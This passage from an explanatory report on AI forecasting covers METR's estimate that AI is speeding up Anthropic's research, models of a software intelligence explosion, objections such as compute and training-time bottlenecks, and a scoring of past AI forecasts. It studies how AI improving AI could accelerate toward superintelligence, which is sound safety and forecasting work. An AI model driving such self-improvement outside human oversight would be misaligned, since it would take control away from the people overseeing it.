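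The three authors disagreed mostly about slow outcomes. Kokotajlo gave an automated coder a 90% chance by April 2030, while Brendan Halstead's forecast reached 90% only in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070. All of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

### The November 2026 forecast

The same three forecasters and three co-authors made the November forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This was a drastic change for Lifland, whose median less than three months earlier had been January 2030 for the automated coder, a much easier milestone.

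Lifland and colleagues reached the SAR date by several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
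| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only results that match METR's November estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. Davidson's model assumes that AI can set off runaway progress without extra chips, which biases it toward early dates. The dates agree partly because most of the methods draw on data from one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or its recent gains have some other cause, several of the dates are wrong.

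The February date comes from the most elaborate method. The AI Futures Model simulates many futures from different assumptions, and the team kept those in which AI was already speeding up overall AI progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The date was later when the team also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at under 4%.

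When a model gives so little weight to something that then seems to happen, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model. They looked for the faulty assumption but reached no strong conclusion, and they call that analysis highly preliminary. The case for blaming the model depends on the quality of the observation, which came from METR.

### What METR found at Anthropic

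The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR calculates that progress has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

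That interval does not include uncertainty about the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

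The share due to AI is even less certain. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which gives the forecasters' figure of 1.7. If the true total were 1.4, the same method would give only about 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which would put that result at the top of his range.

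Outsiders can check little of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for ruling out faster growth in training computation as the explanation and for identifying AI as the main cause. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

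A company's models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's rate showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same technique on a large scale a year later, and the acceleration METR measured is mostly Anthropic catching up. This explanation fits the published scores and METR's lower estimate for the whole industry, but METR saw data that nostalgebraist did not.

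One unusually good model may also account for part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data fitted a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A single jump would not justify extending the steeper line into 2027, but a lasting 63% increase in the rate of progress would still be large.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

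Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates in stages how much AI would have to help each researcher, which is one way to test METR's estimate. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI capability grows through more training computation and better algorithms. If better algorithms alone account for a doubling of overall progress, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

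Researchers also need computation to run experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experimental computation matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computation)

If computation stays on its usual trend, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour, because the labour required rises with the square of the speedup. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates about 10 times. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

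Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now finds speed-ups of this size implausible. The figure of 12 comes from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. He calculates that even a 7-fold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computation, to keep current AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli converts those answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher, but only 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress. He expects the true figure to be a little higher.

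He also thinks METR neglected a rival explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, experimental computation growing at twice its usual rate would alone make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

Anthropic's code output suggests an estimate between Cotra's and Tadepalli's. In July, METR (2026) considered the effect on research if the company's researchers were producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken half of their time, and each line was as good as before, the standard formula gives a research speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Under Cotra's assumptions, algorithms would then improve √2.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, which is a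 substantial acceleration but well short of a doubling. Including AI's help with tasks other than coding would raise this estimate, but assuming that AI writes no padding probably makes it too high.

### Google DeepMind's different result

If AI assistance were already doubling the speed of progress, other leading companies should see some effect. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and capability had risen at a steady rate on the company's internal measure. The company attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually high score to more computation and organisational investment.

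Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have been counting any useful help from AI, whether or not it sped up overall progress. The October report deserves more weight because it gives figures. Tadepalli adds that Google has caught up with its rivals' public models in the past six months, which would be odd if success now depended mainly on having the best AI assistants.

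Writing code faster need not speed up research as much, because agents are better at some parts of the work than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. A project that needs both still has to wait for people to do much of the second part. This gap could close quickly, since OpenAI's overall success rate has been rising fast, but it makes a uniform tenfold speed-up in the autumn of 2026 hard to believe.

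Tadepalli's most basic objection is to the forecast for TED-AI. METR studied how AI helps with AI research. A system that excelled at AI research might still lack the data it would need to master medicine, law or management, and METR's evidence has no bearing on how long that would take. Someone could accept that a SAR will arrive in 2027 and still think TED-AI is very unlikely before 2028.

### Models with later dates

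Modellers can get considerably later dates from similar inputs. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, as METR (2026) noted. He used deliberately cautious assumptions, and his median forecast for when AI would do more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. The results of this autumn came after his forecast and would presumably bring it forward.

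Ege Erdil forecast a much later date in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. He expected AI to be able to do all remote work only around 2045. The main disagreement is over how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In Cotra's formula, a hundred times as much labour with the same computation makes algorithms improve ten times as fast. If progress instead depends mostly on large experiments that reasoning can't replace, the extra labour adds little, and research can speed up only as fast as companies install chips. Erdil also thought AI would need far more data and experience from the rest of the economy before it could do most jobs.

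Erdil wrote when the best time horizon was still below two hours, and progress since then has been much faster than a date of 2045 would suggest. His point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because one cannot tell from Anthropic's published data how much of its acceleration came from more research compute. The filtered AI Futures Model, whose median for a SAR is February 2027, can be tested much sooner than Erdil's forecast.

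## From human-level AI to superintelligence

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 might still be a long way from superintelligence. In surveys, AI researchers have estimated how likely machines are to far exceed human ability soon after reaching it. Modellers have examined whether AI that improves AI would accelerate progress, and what might stop that acceleration.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

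Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed, and to estimate the chance that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The thirty-year estimate varied considerably by group. Of the 170 respondents, the 72 who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 90%, while the 29 from a list of the most cited AI researchers gave 50%. The most cited researchers' median for the first two years was 5%.

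AI Impacts has put similar questions to researchers three times. Grace and colleagues report these medians:

| Event | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |

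The expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but researchers' answers about what would follow HLMI did not change. Only about 300 people answered each question in 2023, and some may never have thought about it before.

Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion: once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. That is hard to reconcile with the answers about AI itself, since a tenfold acceleration of technology would presumably include AI. A straight line between the estimates of a 10% chance of vastly better AI two years after HLMI and a 60% chance after thirty years gives only about 15% after five years.

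The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth wave of its LEAP panel, in late 2025, around the same feedback loop, but asked about early signs of an explosion rather than its probability. One sign was the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had collectively solved three of them already. The result is too small to prove much about self-improving AI, but it suggests that the panel expected slow progress in a skill the loop depends on.

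### How AI could speed up its own improvement

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could then design one better still.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out a modern version. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In their account, AI takes over a growing share of the work of improving algorithms, training data and code, which makes the next AI more capable or cheaper to run. A company can then get more research out of the same chips, and the cycle repeats. Better chips would also help, but factories take years to build, while a company can use better software almost immediately.

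The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than present models. If it had to think a hundred times as long about each task, the estimate would fall to 200,000.

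### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Extra researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because improvements tend to get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, a number economists call *r*.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If *r* is above 1, this larger workforce doubles efficiency again in less time. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, and if *r* is below 1, each takes longer than the one before.

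In the model that Chan and colleagues use,

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ *A*^(λ − β), and *r* = λ / β

where *A* is software efficiency, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They average historical estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then makes progress 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If λ were only half as large, *r* would be about 0.7, and each doubling would take 24% longer than the last.

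Nobody knows how many doublings would lead from expert-level AI to superintelligence. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain, or about twenty doublings, might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs into 30 million better ones that think four times faster. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. That would satisfy the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which requires a lead of roughly twice that gap. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but a million-fold gain is a useful benchmark for the progress superintelligence might require.

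The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the current rate for the efficiency of training:

| λ | *r* | Time for nine doublings (512-fold) | Time for twenty doublings (million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.4 | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.01 | 1 | 3.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 9.3 years | 113 years |

The historical estimates of *r* cannot rule out any of these rows. Their 90% ranges in the three research areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. The estimates rely on crude measures, such as counting the people who published papers in a field. Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. But companies would keep buying chips, so progress in the last row would be faster than the table shows.

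### Davidson's toy model in November 2026

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) builds a toy model around the same condition on returns. When Lifland and colleagues used Davidson's toy model in November 2026, it predicted superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can produce runaway growth. The date in such a model depends mainly on *r* and on how much AI already speeds up research.

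A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the first row of the table starts at the 1.7-fold pace that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings, nine doublings take about ten months instead of seventeen. But this wrongly assumes that AI research is already fully automated.

The one-year date is also conditional, and Davidson is cautious about whether software alone can produce runaway growth. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings made him expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an intelligence explosion would follow, which he calls "far from inevitable". He now thinks better models add far more research labour than he had believed, but he is less sure how much that labour can achieve without more computation. A roughly twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computation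 would prevent any large gain, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that AI's intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim deserves very little confidence without correspondingly strong evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model of accelerating population growth predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but the projections Thorstad cites level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

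His most detailed evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies greatly increased their research spending. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Automated researchers would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries would already have been made.

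The usual reply is that progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, makes this point. In the first row of the table, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress about twice as hard, but it also doubles the number of automated researchers, which multiplies their output by 2^1.40 ≈ 2.6. The net effect is the 31% acceleration. Thorstad's examples therefore show that β is positive, but an explosion depends on whether λ is larger than β.

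The commenter also argues that sustained acceleration is not so extraordinary, because the world economy has accelerated over the very long run. This reply is weaker, because population growth was part of that long acceleration and later slowed.

Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks could limit an intelligence explosion. If a process has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues agree that tasks that resist automation could hold up AI research, but they know of no data on which tasks those will be. A bottleneck of this size would still allow a tenfold acceleration, which would be enormous.

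Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go and protein folding, exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains. This is a good objection to models that measure efficiency. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise notes that these models describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the amount of AI labour soars, and leave out growth in intelligence itself. He considers them something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Greenblatt already allows for diminishing gains, since he guesses that a million-fold improvement in software would produce a fairly modest lead over the best human experts.

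That modest lead also limits how far Thorstad's argument applies to forecasts of superintelligence. Some of the people he criticises imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than humans, which would require long-sustained growth. When a reader asked why a few days of acceleration would not be enough, Thorstad replied that a short burst would be impressive but would not be a real break in history. He may be right, but a short burst could still produce AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

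### Experiments, computation and training time

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computation for experiments. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek adjusted their mix of staff and computation as wages and chip prices changed between 2014 and 2024.

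Whitfill and Wu's two methods gave opposite answers. When they counted all research computation alike, labour and computation were good substitutes, which would make a software-only explosion at least possible. They then measured computation by how many experiments it would allow at close to the size of the newest models. These experiments need more computation as models grow. On this measure, extra labour was almost useless without extra experiments, and they consider a software-only explosion implausible in that case.

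The data cannot show which method is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training.

The formula that Cotra used to check METR's estimate lies between these extremes, giving labour and experimental computation equal weight. Historical estimates of λ come from years when both were growing. If the 1.40 measures the combined return on both, labour alone would account for half of it, or 0.70, and progress would fade as in the last row of the table. Chan and colleagues warn that growing computation may have inflated the estimates in this way. They also note that most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, so the true *r* could be higher.

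Small experiments may also miss important ideas. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), millions of automated researchers with small experiment budgets could test millions of small models and still miss an advance like the transformer.

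Training time is another limit. In the first row of the table, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks and the twentieth less than a day, but major training runs can last three months or more. Ord shows that if each cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite at a fixed date. Companies might shorten the cycle by improving an existing model after pretraining instead of training a new one from scratch.

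Even without shortcuts, five years is long enough for twenty three-month training rounds. If efficiency doubled each round, the total gain would be about a million-fold. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would follow within weeks of AGI, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence by 2036 if AGI arrives early in the 2030s.

### Combining the two factors

A forecast of superintelligence multiplies the chance of reaching AGI by the chance of going further in time:

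P(superintelligence by 2036) = P(AGI by some earlier year) × P(the step is completed in the time left)

If the earlier year is 2031, five years are left. That single product omits cases in which AGI arrives after 2031 and superintelligence follows quickly, so the table below adds them. Both sets of inputs are illustrative, not published forecasts.

| | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2031 | 8% | 80% |
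| Superintelligence within the next five years | 15% | 90% |
| Product | 1.2% | 72% |
| AGI between 2032 and 2036 | 7% | 10% |
| Superintelligence in the time left | 10% | 70% |
| Product | 0.7% | 7% |
| **Superintelligence by the end of 2036** | **about 2%** | **79%** |

The cautious AGI figures assume that LEAP's 20% chance by 2039 is spread evenly over the years, and the chances of going beyond AGI come from the AI Impacts survey. The confident column suits someone who accepts the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues and expects the feedback loop to accelerate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently moved towards this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but the AI Futures Project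 would call it only top-expert-dominating AI.

Confidence about just one factor does not produce a high total. Combining the cautious AGI figures with the confident chances of going further gives 12%, and the opposite combination gives 13%. Two people could therefore agree closely on the date of AGI and still give chances of superintelligence by 2036 that differ about sixfold.

The cautious total is probably too low, even if one accepts its sources. Companies will probably have AGI internally before the dates LEAP gives. The AI Impacts respondents also estimated what would follow HLMI regardless of when it arrived. If AGI arrives by 2031, progress will have been faster than most of them expected, which makes a quick transition to superintelligence more likely.

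The confident total of 79% may instead be too high, because its AGI figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent superintelligence before 2037 would reduce the total to about 55%.

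## How past forecasts have fared

People have predicted when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and the predicted dates have tended to stay about the same number of years away. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions spanning six decades and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts showed the same pattern. The dataset is small, though, and people who publish predictions are not a random sample of people with opinions on the subject.

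Newer medians fit the pattern only loosely. Those from the 2023 AI Impacts survey and LEAP's conditional forecast of spring 2026 were both 24 years ahead, but those from earlier AI Impacts surveys were much further ahead. A suspicious cluster of forecasts also doesn't show which date is right. The only direct test is to wait, which so far has provided little evidence. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2022, and the 10% dates for the four groups surveyed fell between 2020 and 2024. Those years passed without HLMI, an outcome to which these forecasts had given a 90% chance. A sceptic who had said 1% would deserve only slightly more credit, having given that outcome a 99% chance.

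The 2022 Persuasion Tournament's question about AGI by 2030 still has four years left. Until then, the best evidence of how accurate those forecasts are is how similar forecasters did on questions with earlier deadlines.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Epoch AI also scored a survey that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast AI progress during that year. In October 2026 Todd reviewed forecasts by several groups, including those he made as a member of LEAP.

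| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | 2022 | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| A problem of Millennium Prize rank solved by about 2054 (AI researchers' median) | December 2024 | Solved in September 2026 | Too slow |
| FrontierMath: 40% by the end of 2025 (AI Digest respondents) | Start of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
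| FrontierMath: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Cybench: 62% by the end of 2025 (AI Digest respondents) | Start of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified: 88% by the end of 2025 (AI Digest respondents) | Start of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| 80% time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 (LEAP medians) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Too slow |
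| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $16 billion combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025 (AI Digest respondents) | Start of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| 2% of Americans calling technology the country's top problem (AI Digest respondents) | Start of 2025 | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| No large effect on GDP or employment yet (most forecasters) | 2025 | None so far | Right |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity contests, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in Python software.

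The two FrontierMath rows show that accuracy depends on the forecaster as well as the question. AI Digest's respondents predicted the score at the end of 2025 almost exactly. Todd, forecasting eight months later, expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than AI had reached by the end of 2025. He was still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts' median forecast was 75% by 2030.

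Todd gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that doubled from 2% to 4% should later double from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, rather than rise only to 12%.

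The time-horizon forecast went out of date fastest. In the spring wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the record would be at the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, but before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours and fell a little short of the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach both in under a month. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the public's was 2037. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours before spring 2027.

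A forecaster can also be too quick to declare a forecast wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looked back in March at predictions she had made in January. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five for the previous leader, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative. But that estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's November figure had risen only to 27 hours, close to her original median. The new figure comes from harder tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

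### Twenty-eight years early

The largest error in the table concerns mathematics. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had estimated a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

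The forecasts by LEAP's experts look much better than those by the researchers surveyed in December 2024. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that the most confident quarter of experts gave 81% and the least confident quarter gave 30%.

Most of the apparent difference between the two surveys comes from how they express the forecast. If each group thought the yearly chance was constant, a 60% chance by the end of 2040, forecast in the summer of 2025, implies about 7% by September 2026. A median of 2054, forecast in December 2024, implies about 4% by the same month. The second forecast can therefore be described as wrong by 28 years or as having given the event a 4% chance, and the 4% figure makes it sound like a bad miss but not an absurd one.

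### Why revenue beat the forecasts

The revenue forecast is the most important miss outside mathematics, because revenue measures what customers spend rather than how models score on tests. AI Digest gave respondents an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even from the higher baseline, tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Forecasts were too low again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach revenue of $90 billion a year by December, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

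### Which groups came closest

In Todd's review, superforecasters and the general public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts came closer but still underestimated the pace of AI progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Besides the Olympiad, tournament participants forecast AI's scores on three benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, academic exam questions and the comprehension of long texts. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

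Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy to experts answering in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to become much cheaper than it did, and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was. The superforecasters' errors on AI therefore seem specific to that subject. Superforecasters may have already corrected them, since in spring 2026 those in LEAP expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

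Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which favours simple rules. Even so, the result gives some support to modellers who extrapolate from time horizons, at least over a few years.

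Accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't seem to show whose AGI date to trust. Epoch AI divided AI Digest's respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores and was slightly less accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the tournament, too, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

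The AI Digest comparison covers a narrow range of views. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and ninety per cent of them expected HLMI by 2040. People who expect HLMI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2035 can easily agree about next year's benchmarks. Hardly any respondents thought HLMI would take until 2080, so the survey can't show how accurate such people's forecasts would have been.

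### The dates that company leaders gave

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the eleven predictions it tracks by 4 September, and found four of them wrong:

- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
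- Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training as radiologists.

The one success came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who predicted that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The site selects the "loudest" predictions and relies on AI models to check its verdicts, so the one-in-five success rate doesn't show how often such people are right. The site is useful for the individual cases.

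Of the forecasts whose dates have passed, Musk's came closest to predicting superintelligence, and it was wrong. Amodei's forecast looks more late than wrong. AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, although "most" may be well below 90% and Google is not a typical employer. Hinton confused a capability with its effect on jobs. The Ledger graded his forecast by the number of American radiologists, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but that number could have grown even if the software had been excellent.

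Whether Altman's prediction came true depends heavily on the grader. The Ledger marks it as a miss. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, rated a very similar prediction of their own, that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", as fairly accurate. They pointed to Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning $500 million a year by September 2025. "Joining the workforce" has no agreed meaning, so neither verdict is obviously mistaken.

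When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to eighteen. This rule is hard to extend to AGI because it could mean adding up to a year or multiplying the wait by up to three, and eighteen months of product launches aren't enough to show which is right. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Adding a year would move the end of that period from 2030 to 2031, while tripling the wait would move it to 2040.

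### AI 2027 against events

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo express each result as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means that events are moving half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they raised their estimate to about 75%.

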